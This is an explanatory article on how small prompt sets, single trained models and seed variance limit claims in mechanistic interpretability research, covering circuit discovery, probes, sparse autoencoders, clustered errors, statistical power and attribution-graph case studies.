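# Small prompt sets, single models and seed variance in interpretability claims

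## What interpretability researchers sample, and how findings are made

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Its mechanistic branch tries to describe that computation in terms a person can follow. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The findings come from experiments on particular inputs in a particular trained network, and researchers often don't know how far the findings hold beyond that sample.

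The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word of a text to another. They generated their sentences from 15 templates with slots for names, places and objects, such as "While … and … were working at the …, … gave a … to …". The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Each template had two versions, one for each order of the opening names.

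Putting two different names from a list of 100, in order, into 30 frames gives 297,000 sentences, even before varying the place or the object. The number of possible sentences is therefore practically unlimited, but they all come from 15 frames (or 30, counting both name orders). Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. With the other heads neutralised, the 26 heads kept 87% of the model's average margin between the two names.

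That result is detailed, but it doesn't show whether the same heads would turn up with other sentence frames, or in another GPT-2 small trained by the same recipe from different starting weights. It also doesn't show whether a larger or newer model solves the task in a similar way.

### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these logits into probabilities. The model processes the input through a series of layers before producing the logits; GPT-2 small has 12. An activation is the vector of numbers that an internal component produces for a token in a given input. The model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input.

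The residual stream is the running total that connects the layers. For each token it starts as a vector that represents the token itself, and every layer adds to it. In the notation of Rai and colleagues, slightly simplified, the update is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the token's vector after layer l, a(l) is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and f(l) is the output of its feed-forward block (also known as an MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Because the layers only add, whatever a component in layer 2 contributes is still available as input in layer 9. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever the output of one component forms part of the input of another.

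At each token, an attention head assigns a weight to that token and to each earlier one, takes a weighted average of their information, and adds the result to the residual stream at that position. Wang and colleagues report that, in the IOI circuit, heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" has occurred twice. Heads in layers 7 and 8 use that signal to steer later heads away from "John". These later heads, called Name Mover Heads, then put most of their weight on the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. Researchers refer to a head by layer and index, so "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9.

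### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe the usual method. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it, a metric, and how finely to divide the model. They then intervene on the parts repeatedly to remove those the behaviour does not need. For indirect object identification (IOI), the usual metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name ("Mary") minus the logit of the other name ("John"). Conmy and colleagues add that researchers repeat these steps with a slightly different dataset, or a different division of the model, until the explanation satisfies them. The prompts in a circuit study are therefore partly chosen during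 the search, so they are hard to treat as a random sample from any population.

The interventions need pairs of prompts: a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt that closely resembles it but lacks the feature of interest. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, corrupt an IOI sentence by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes "John" and "Mary" about equally likely completions. Wang and colleagues replace all the names with three unrelated ones. The choice of corruption matters because the experiment can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden, with "Germany" and "America" as the answers. Swapping one leader for the other reveals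 the parts of the model that distinguish them but misses any part that handles political leaders in general.

Activation patching then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store those as well.
3. Run it on one of the two prompts again, but overwrite the activation of a single component with its stored value from the other run, and see how far the metric moves.

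Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run (noising) tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can disagree. If the behaviour needs both component A and component B, breaking either one damages it, but restoring A alone does nothing. If either component is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but breaking only one does nothing. Patching can be done with a single pair of prompts. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, uses one pair but notes that researchers normally sweep over layers, positions and many prompt pairs. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that a patching result doesn't show how the model behaves on other prompts.

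GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by the count of Hanna and colleagues, so patching them one at a time is slow. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, tested against earlier methods, estimates the effect of every edge at once. An edge's score is

(z′ − z) · ∇L

where z and z′ are the edge's clean and corrupted activations and ∇L is the gradient, the rate at which the loss (here the metric with its sign reversed) changes with the input of the receiving component. Two forward passes and one backward pass score all the edges for a given pair of prompts.

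Researchers then choose a cutoff, for example by keeping the k edges with the largest absolute scores. The automated method of Conmy and colleagues skips the approximation. It works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal shifts the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold. Wang and colleagues worked by hand but also used a cutoff to decide some of the circuit's members. They kept eight "backup" heads whose effect exceeded 2%, a decision they describe as arbitrary.

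Finally, researchers check faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when corrupted activations replace everything outside it. Hanna and colleagues compute (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the metric's value for the circuit, b is its value for the full model on clean prompts and b′ is its value for the full model on corrupted prompts. A result of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model on clean prompts, and 0 means it does no better than the full model on corrupted ones. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that contain 1–2% of the model's edges and recover at least 85% of its performance.

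*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. Each edge has a score on each pair of prompts. The quantity of interest is the edge's average score over the whole population of prompts that express the behaviour, but researchers only have its average over a finite sample. The selection rule uses these sample averages to choose the circuit. A different sample would give different averages, which may change whether an edge near the cutoff is included.

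### How researchers train probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from a model's activations. To train one, a researcher runs the model on labelled inputs and records the activation at a chosen layer and token position for each. The probe computes w·x + b from an activation x, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that the sign of the result matches the labels as often as possible. The researcher then scores the probe on examples it did not train on. With IOI sentences, one could record the residual stream at the final "to" and train a probe to tell whether the indirect object was the first or the second name in the sentence. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, a common kind of linear probe, has a single best solution for any given training set, so its random starting point hardly matters. Chance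 enters mostly through which examples the researcher collected and which of those went into training.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations of the model under study as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In a basic version, an activation x goes through two steps:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list f holds one number for each dictionary entry, measuring how strongly that entry is active, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts E, D, b and c on activations from a very large amount of ordinary text to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. Each column of D is a feature, a direction in the space of activations. Researchers then read the passages on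 which a feature is active and try to name it. For GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 numbers per token, a widely available SAE has 24,576 features, 32 times as many.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies such features to the IOI task itself, again in GPT-2 small, to study the prompts on which the model fails. Unlike the simple probe, an SAE can do about equally well on its training objective with many different dictionaries. The starting weights help determine which dictionary training produces, so researchers have to retrain an SAE with a different seed to find out whether the two share most of their features.

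### Where chance enters

A random seed fixes random choices in an experiment, but papers differ in which choices it fixes, so "repeated over several seeds" can mean different things. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), which studies how one model picks up traits from data that another model generated, uses five seeds per condition. Each seed sets the starting weights of the part being trained and the order of the data, but all five runs share one dataset. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) also uses five seeds, but each one redraws the prompts that define the interpretability tools, while the evaluation prompts stay the same. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trains probes on 11 models to detect whether an answer is correct, and its three seeds mainly control how the data are split into training and test examples.

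Counting everything that could have come out otherwise, a finding about a model's internals depends on at least five draws.

| Where chance enters | What another draw could change | Common practice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Sentence frames, words, corrupted versions | Hundreds or thousands of sentences, few frames |
| Seed of the model | Starting weights, sometimes the order of the training data | One training run |
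| Seed of the SAE or probe | Which dictionary the SAE learns; which examples train the probe | One SAE; sometimes several data splits for a probe |
| Choice of model | Size, architecture, training data | One model, or a few |
| Choice of auditors | Skill, tools and the order in which people try ideas | A handful of teams |

Auditors matter only in auditing games, in which researchers train a model, called a planted model, to have a hidden behaviour and ask auditors who do not know the behaviour to find it. Success depends on the auditors as well as the model, and recruiting many auditors is expensive.

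The typical study varies its prompts more than anything else, though usually within narrow limits. Hanna and colleagues used 1,000 IOI sentences from the original generator, and their other five tasks ranged from 190 to 2,000 examples. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, fixes the corrupted inputs in advance so that all methods face the same test. This is sensible for ranking methods, but it also means that the results don't reflect variation in the choice of corrupted inputs. Two studies can also get different results for the same task in the same model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports that GPT-2 small has an accuracy of 79.7% on IOI, while Wang and colleagues report 99.3%. Wang and colleagues count a prompt as correct whenever the model scores "Mary" above "John". A stricter criterion or a different set of sentences in the other paper could explain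 the gap.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that most circuit analysis looks at a single model, often at a single training checkpoint. They add that researchers typically don't know whether a circuit found in GPT-2 small also exists in GPT-2 medium or in a copy trained from another seed. Hanna and colleagues describe GPT-2 small as the model that circuit researchers study most often, so even the combined literature relies heavily on one training run.

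Adding prompts does not show whether a result holds across training seeds. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), which trains every model with three seeds, distinguishes the confidence interval within one seed, which measures certainty about that one trained model, from the spread across seeds, which shows how much of a difference survives retraining. The 100,000 sentences behind the IOI figures provide the first kind of evidence, measuring very precisely what OpenAI's GPT-2 small does on those 15 frames.

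Wang and colleagues defend their narrow focus by comparing their circuit to model organisms in biology, where close study of one species reveals phenomena that matter well beyond it. They expect the same from studying a clearly defined task in a single model. The analogy is a reasonable way to choose what to study. But biologists learn which results carry over by studying other species, and for language models it is not obvious what "the same circuit" should mean.

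Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, starting parameters and training data, and points out that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Nothing in the architecture would make head 9.6 a Name Mover again after retraining, so a list of head numbers describes only one instance. A claim might carry over to other instances if it concerns function (some heads copy the remaining name), rough depth in the network, or the point in training at which such heads appear.

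Testing claims of this sort requires copies of a model trained from different random seeds. Trott used the Pythia suite, a family of openly released language models with nine seeds available at each of four small sizes. OpenAI released only one set of weights for GPT-2 small, so checking whether the 26 heads would form again requires training another copy from scratch or finding one that someone else has trained.

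## What a sample of prompts and models can support: the statistics

A population is the whole set of cases that a claim covers, and a sample is the set of cases that researchers observed. The sample in the IOI study is 100,000 sentences and one trained network. The population depends on what the researchers want to claim. It could be every sentence that the 15 templates can generate, or every English sentence in which someone gives something to one of two named people. It could also be all of those sentences in every network that the GPT-2 small training recipe might have produced. The same data support these three claims to very different degrees.

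*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this reasoning to benchmark scores. It treats the questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" and the average score as an estimate of the average over that population. Confidence intervals for circuits and probes also assume random sampling, but the hand-picked prompts of circuit studies rarely meet that assumption. The calculations below are close to a best case because they leave out any bias in how researchers chose their examples.

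### Intervals for small counts

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the sample by a method that would capture the true population value in 95% of repeated samples. For an average over n independent observations with standard deviation s, the standard error is s/√n, and the usual interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For proportions in small samples, statisticians often prefer the Wilson interval, which never extends below 0 or above 1:

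(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed proportion and z is 1.96. Suppose that disabling an attention head breaks the behaviour on 24 of 30 prompts. With p̂ = 0.8 and n = 30, the centre of the interval is 0.766 and its half-width is 0.139, so it runs from about 63% to 90%. The researchers can say that the head matters on most prompts of this kind, but not whether it matters on two thirds of them or nine tenths.

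If a circuit passes all 30 of 30 independent prompts, the result is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% in the population. A circuit that fails on a fraction f of the population passes all 30 with probability (1 − f)^30, which is 5% when f is 9.5%. At this 5% threshold, the upper bound on f is about 3/n after n prompts without a failure, so 300 such prompts lower it to about 1%.

The same arithmetic applies to training runs, but researchers usually have far fewer of them. Suppose a team trains three models from different seeds and finds a mechanism in all three. If the mechanism formed in only 37% of all training runs, this would still happen 5% of the time, because 0.37 cubed is about 0.05. The one-sided 95% lower bound, the smallest rate that the data do not rule out at that level, is therefore 37%. Nine out of nine, the most that Trott's set of Pythia models could yield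 at any one size, raises the bound to 72%. To raise it to 90%, a team would need to find the mechanism in 29 out of 29 seeds. The calculation also applies to the handful of teams in an auditing game.

### Prompts that come in groups

All of these figures assume independent observations. The unit of replication is whatever researchers must sample again, independently of the rest, to get a new observation. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares how language models learn under different training conditions, with one training run per condition. Its methods section acknowledges that this rules out formal inference about the conditions. Each run provided thousands of training steps, but successive steps are too similar to count as separate observations.

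Prompts from one template have a similar problem. Replacing "Mary" with "Alice" in a fixed frame gives a new sentence, but much of what makes the sentence easy or hard for the model stays the same. Statisticians measure the overlap with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between groups (here, templates) rather than within them. With m prompts in each template, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor called the design effect:

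design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. If 300 prompts come from 15 templates, so that m = 20, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, and the 300 prompts are as informative as about 29 independent ones.

Adding more names beyond that point doesn't help much, because as m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 30 in this example. At that value of ρ, the 100,000 IOI sentences would count as about 30 independent ones for a claim about new sentence frames. The naive standard error on the model's 99.3% success rate is 0.03 percentage points, but with 30 effective prompts it would be about 1.5 points. Spreading the original 300 prompts over 100 templates, three to a template, would raise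 the effective sample size to 150 with the same number of model runs.

The value 0.5 is only an illustration, but benchmark data suggest that it is plausible. Miller computed clustered standard errors, which allow for grouping, on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. The method adds a term to the ordinary squared standard error for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when both questions scored above the overall average or both scored below it, so the error grows when scores within a group tend to be alike. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM repeats each mathematics question in several languages. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Miller's figures, assuming for simplicity that groups are equal in size.

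| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ naive error | Effective questions | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 | 0.09 |

These are benchmark scores, so the table doesn't give the right ρ for a circuit's faithfulness on IOI templates. Researchers can estimate ρ from their own results by comparing variation between templates with variation within them, although 15 templates give only a rough estimate. Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few groups.

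Miller points out that grouping also breaks the assumption behind an ordinary bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on samples drawn with replacement from the original data. Redrawing single sentences keeps nearly every template in every sample, so the results look stable only because the templates barely change. If the claim extends to new templates, the appropriate fix is to redraw whole templates.

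*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026), which searches models for internal interfaces that several behaviours share, likewise treats its number of prompt families as the limit on precision for any claim about families in general. It uses five seeds for the interfaces and five for the prompts, but only three main families of natural prompts. Adding independently designed families would improve that precision more than adding templates from the same rules. In the meantime, it reports the worst family and the result of leaving out each family in turn, so that a narrow pooled interval can't hide poor results in one family.

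### Seeds and prompts together

Claims about a training recipe involve two samples at once: one of seeds and one of prompts. Write the score of the model from seed s on prompt p as

y(s, p) = μ + a(s) + b(p) + e(s, p)

where μ is the average over all seeds and prompts, a(s) is how far that model lies above or below the average, b(p) is the same for the prompt, and e(s, p) is whatever remains. The score could be a circuit's faithfulness or the effect of removing one component. Now average the scores of S models that all run on the same P prompts. The seed part of this average is the mean of S independent values of a, which has variance σ²_seed/S. The prompt part is the mean of P independent values of b, with variance σ²_prompt/P. Independent variances add, so

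variance of the average ≈ σ²_seed/S + σ²_prompt/P

The remainder contributes a further σ²_e/(S × P). That is usually small because the denominator is so large, and the formula ignores it.

Suppose that scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds and 0.2 across prompts. The number of seeds can still matter, even though the standard deviation across prompts is four times as large. The standard errors are as follows.

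| Seeds | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 300 | 0.025 |

With one model, the seed term stays at 0.05² however many prompts researchers add, so the standard error never falls below 0.05. Five models on 30 prompts each, or 150 runs, give a smaller standard error than one model on 3,000 prompts. This comparison leaves out the cost of training, and training four more large language models may not be feasible.

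A study of one model also cannot measure σ_seed. With 3,000 prompts, it would capture only the variation between prompts and give a standard error of 0.2/√3,000, or 0.004. The true standard error for a claim about the recipe is about fourteen times as large. Under the conference checklist attached to *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), researchers should state which source of variation an error bar captures, such as the train/test split, the initialisation or the whole run.

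Researchers with several models can reduce the standard error without extra runs by testing each model on different prompts. In the table, all five models run on the same 30 prompts, so the peculiarities of those prompts affect every model and don't average out. If each model gets 30 fresh prompts, the prompt term becomes 0.2²/150 and the standard error drops from 0.043 to 0.028. The models can then no longer be compared prompt by prompt, which matters if the question is how they differ.

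These numbers are too optimistic for two reasons. If the prompts come from templates, P should be the effective sample size, so 300 prompts with an effective size of 29 give a one-model error of about 0.062. A spread estimated from five seeds is also uncertain, so a 95% interval for the recipe should extend about 2.8 standard errors on either side, not 1.96.

### Clark and the fixed-effect fallacy

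Psychologists worked through this problem half a century ago. In a typical language experiment, a few dozen people respond to a few dozen words, and the analyst asks whether the result would hold for other people. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticised the field for not asking whether it would also hold for other words. A factor is random if the cases in the study stand for a larger population, and fixed if they are the only cases of interest. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a meta-analysis of reasoning experiments, notes that researchers who study syllogisms want conclusions about all syllogisms, not just the few they used. An analysis that treats participants as random and items as fixed can't support such conclusions. On a web page about his research, *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, Clark describes the resulting statistical claims as "not just false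 but often wildly exaggerated".

Later simulations support his claim, at least for bad cases. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect and counted how often common tests found one anyway. In extreme cases, the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate.

Brain-scanning research also continued to treat stimuli as fixed. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) compares two possible titles for the same study. One reports a stronger response to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the other reports a stronger response to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second, but an analysis that treats the words as fixed supports only the first. Westfall and colleagues reviewed 100 brain-scanning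 experiments and judged that 63 of them (interval 53% to 72%) had used several stimuli in a setting that called for generalising beyond them. They knew of no primary study in the field that had modelled both people and stimuli as random.

Their simulations also show that a bigger sample can make the problem worse if it adds participants rather than stimuli. They varied the number of participants and the number of stimuli between 16 and 64, with moderate differences between stimuli. Allowing for the variation between stimuli cut the standardised effect by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. The extra participants made the estimate very precise for those 16 stimuli, but not for stimuli in general. Running thousands of prompts on a single network gives the same false precision about models.

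Psychologists did not accept Clark's remedy in every case. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, acknowledged its "profound effect" on practice but disputed how others had applied it. According to Schuurman's (2011) seminar slides on the debate, they argued that researchers often match items across conditions, or rotate them so that every item appears in every condition, instead of picking the items for each condition independently. Careful matching removes most of the bias, and the ordinary analysis over participants is then adequate.

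Activation patching is a matched design, since each corrupted prompt differs from its clean partner in one respect. This pairing strengthens the comparison between conditions by cancelling whatever makes a particular sentence easy or hard overall. But if the effect of patching a head differs from one sentence frame to another, pairing doesn't show what the effect would be in frames the researchers didn't write.

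### Power: what an experiment could have detected

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect that exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) give the example of comparing two dialogue systems when 65% of all people prefer system B. A study with 100 raters has a better than 80% chance of reaching statistical significance, while one with 25 raters has about a 30% chance.

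Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 25 raters, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 18 votes (72%) for the winner, so every significant result in favour of system B overstates the true 65%. If journals and conferences mostly publish significant results, the published effects from small studies will be too large on average. Occasionally, a small study will even find a significant effect in the wrong direction.

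Card and colleagues then estimated power for published results on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. On MRPC, whose test set has 1,725 examples, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.62 percentage points for the comparison to have 80% power. Papers that claimed a new best score on MRPC reported an average gain of 0.63 points over their baselines. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the improvements they examined came from adequately powered comparisons. Because most of the papers reported no significance test, that estimate relies on a statistical model of how often two systems agree, but it is hard to doubt that many of the comparisons were underpowered.

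Miller supplies a formula for planning a comparison between two systems that answer the same questions. In the simplest case, with no randomness in the answers themselves,

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · ω² / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, ω² is the variance of the per-question differences, and the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. Miller's example sets ω² to 1/9 and δ to 0.03, which requires 969 independent questions. The formula also works backwards. With 30 prompts and the same variance, the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect is 0.17. If two circuits score 0.80 and 0.87 on those prompts, the data can't show which one is better, and a verdict that the two are "equivalent" would be just as premature.

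Part of the variance in an ordinary benchmark comes from randomly sampling the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, this part is two thirds of the total. Reading the next-token probabilities directly removes it, and circuit studies routinely do this when they measure logit differences. The remaining variance that matters comes from the choice of prompts and, for wider claims, the choice of model.

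Researchers can plan the number of seeds in the same way. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of perhaps ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation of the difference between conditions. The researcher then uses that estimate to calculate how many seeds are needed to detect the smallest difference of interest. If the standard deviation and the difference of interest are both 0.05, Miller's formula, with seeds in place of questions, gives about eight seeds. Detecting a difference of 0.025 takes 32. For most language models, the pilot alone would cost more than the whole study.

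Software for such calculations now exists. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that computes clustered and paired error bars directly from a table of evaluation results, using statistics that are all decades old, according to its description. Few interpretability papers seem to calculate power, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does so for a negative finding, where it matters most. Its test for whether a circuit works better on the kind of words it came from has 80% power only for accuracy advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller ones.

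### When a small sample is enough

A claim about how one trained network behaves on one prompt needs no confidence interval, because the trained network is a fixed function. If a researcher patches head 9.6 on one sentence and measures how far the logit difference falls, the result is exact for that network and sentence, up to small rounding differences between machines. One such result can establish that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is.

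A narrow population can also make sampling unnecessary. A small model can run on all 297,000 IOI sentences that differ only in their names and frames, so the average over them has no sampling error. If a paper limits its claim to those frames and that network, nobody can fault its sample.

Large effects also need few observations. By Miller's formula, detecting a mean difference equal to its standard deviation across prompts takes about eight independent prompts for 80% power, or about ten with a small-sample correction. If removing a component breaks the behaviour on all 30 independent prompts tested, the lower confidence bound on how often it does so is about 90%, which is enough to support the claim that the component usually matters.

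A small sample can support a claim about a wide population only if the effect is consistent as well as large. If a head is crucial in one sentence frame and unimportant in another, 30 prompts from the first frame will show a large, uniform effect. Only prompts from other frames could reveal the difference. If the claim extends to retrained models, only testing other models could show whether the effect varies between them.

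## Case studies of single prompts: showing that a mechanism exists and how common it is

Papers that examine a mechanism on one prompt often go on to make a different kind of claim, about how the network works in general. An existence claim is that a mechanism occurs in at least one case. A prevalence claim is about how often it occurs in a given population of prompts or models, and a universal claim is that it occurs in every member of that population.

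Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model picks a rhyme word before writing the line that ends with it. They test one couplet well, by altering the proposed mechanism and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

| Claim | Example | The couplet shows the mechanism | The couplet shows that the mechanism is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model picks the word early in at least one couplet | Proves the claim | Leaves the claim open |
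| Prevalence | It does so in at least half of all couplets | Weak support if the couplet was a random draw, none if researchers chose it for its result | Weak evidence against, on the same condition |
| Universal | It does so in every couplet | Leaves the claim open | Refutes the claim |

Proving a universal claim by experiment means checking every member of the population, which is feasible only for narrow populations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) plotted how individual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, respond to all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99. There are too many possible couplets to check them all in this way.

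### A prompt drawn at random and a prompt chosen for its result

If a mechanism is found on a single randomly drawn prompt, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its prevalence is 5%, by the same calculation that gave 37% for three successes in three training runs. This result rules out only that the mechanism is very rare.

A prompt that researchers chose because the method worked on it supports no figure at all. If the mechanism occurs in a fraction p of the population, and they try N random prompts and publish one success, the chance that they had at least one to publish is

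1 − (1 − p)^N

If a mechanism appears on 1% of prompts, researchers who try 300 randomly chosen prompts have a 95% chance of finding at least one that shows it. If it appears on 0.1%, they have the same chance after 3,000 prompts. Readers who see only the published prompt can't tell these situations from one in which the mechanism is nearly always present. They could calculate a rate if they knew how many prompts were tried and how many showed the mechanism. Selection can also happen before any experiment, when researchers write a prompt that seems to call for the mechanism.

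A long search does not undermine the claim that a mechanism exists, because a mechanism that took 300 attempts to find is still there. But some apparent successes may be false, and a longer search turns up more of them. Researchers can guard against this by testing the chosen prompt with new experiments that were not used to select it.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

The best-known collection of single-prompt studies comes from Anthropic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. Its nodes are mostly features, which are much finer units than the attention heads of the IOI circuit. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method, which has seven steps:

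1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, it learns a large dictionary of features, but it reads the residual stream and predicts the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks instead of rewriting an activation. A feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the predictions for that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. Put these features in place of the feed-forward blocks. The result is called the replacement model. In an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a varied set of test prompts.
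3. Run the chosen prompt and correct the replacement model on it. At each layer and token, add an error term that makes up the difference between the predicted and actual outputs, and hold the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. The corrected version reproduces the original output exactly, but only for this prompt.
4. Calculate the edges. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t), where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the effect of one unit of s on the input to t. Because step 3 froze the attention weights, these effects simply add up, so the total input to t is the sum of its incoming edges.
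5. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. The usual settings cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain.
6. Label the features, as with an SAE, and group related ones by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.
7. Suppress or insert a group of features in the original model and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

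The last step is essential because two models can give the same output for different reasons, and because people make the judgments in step 6. Lindsey and colleagues chose labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, and they tried to run these validation experiments only after picking a case. Some checks are still uninformative because the way they intervene guarantees that certain direct effects between features will agree with the graph. They therefore treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

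### Dallas and the rhyming rabbit

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer from similar sentences, or it could first work out the state and then its capital. In the graph, features for Dallas feed into features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also shows a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both routes.

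Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values, a stronger intervention than switching them off. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made it produce words that were not capitals. They also built a graph for the same question about Oakland and replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with the California features from the Oakland graph, and the model answered "Sacramento".

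A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step representing the state on this prompt. They don't show how often it does this on other questions of this type. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work that found two-step recall in some cases but not all, and they consider their results consistent with it.

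Lindsey and colleagues' study of poetry includes some evidence of how common the mechanism is. Given the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise and choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features on the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". The "rabbit" features also influenced the word "like" in the middle of the line, which suggests that the model was building a sentence that could end in "rabbit".

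Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, but they don't give the number of poems. They suggest that in the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may lack features for the planned words. If the features they found reflect planning, the model planned in at least about half of those poems. We can't extend that estimate to poems in general without knowing how the researchers chose the poems.

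They also inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. If the 25 poems count as the independent observations, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 84%. The experiment measures how often the model follows a planned word that researchers have inserted, not how often it plans one unaided.

### Success on about a quarter of prompts

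Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify precisely. The published cases come from the successes, and the researchers say that even in these cases their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic also notes in its public summary of the research that the method captures only part of the computation, even on short, simple prompts.

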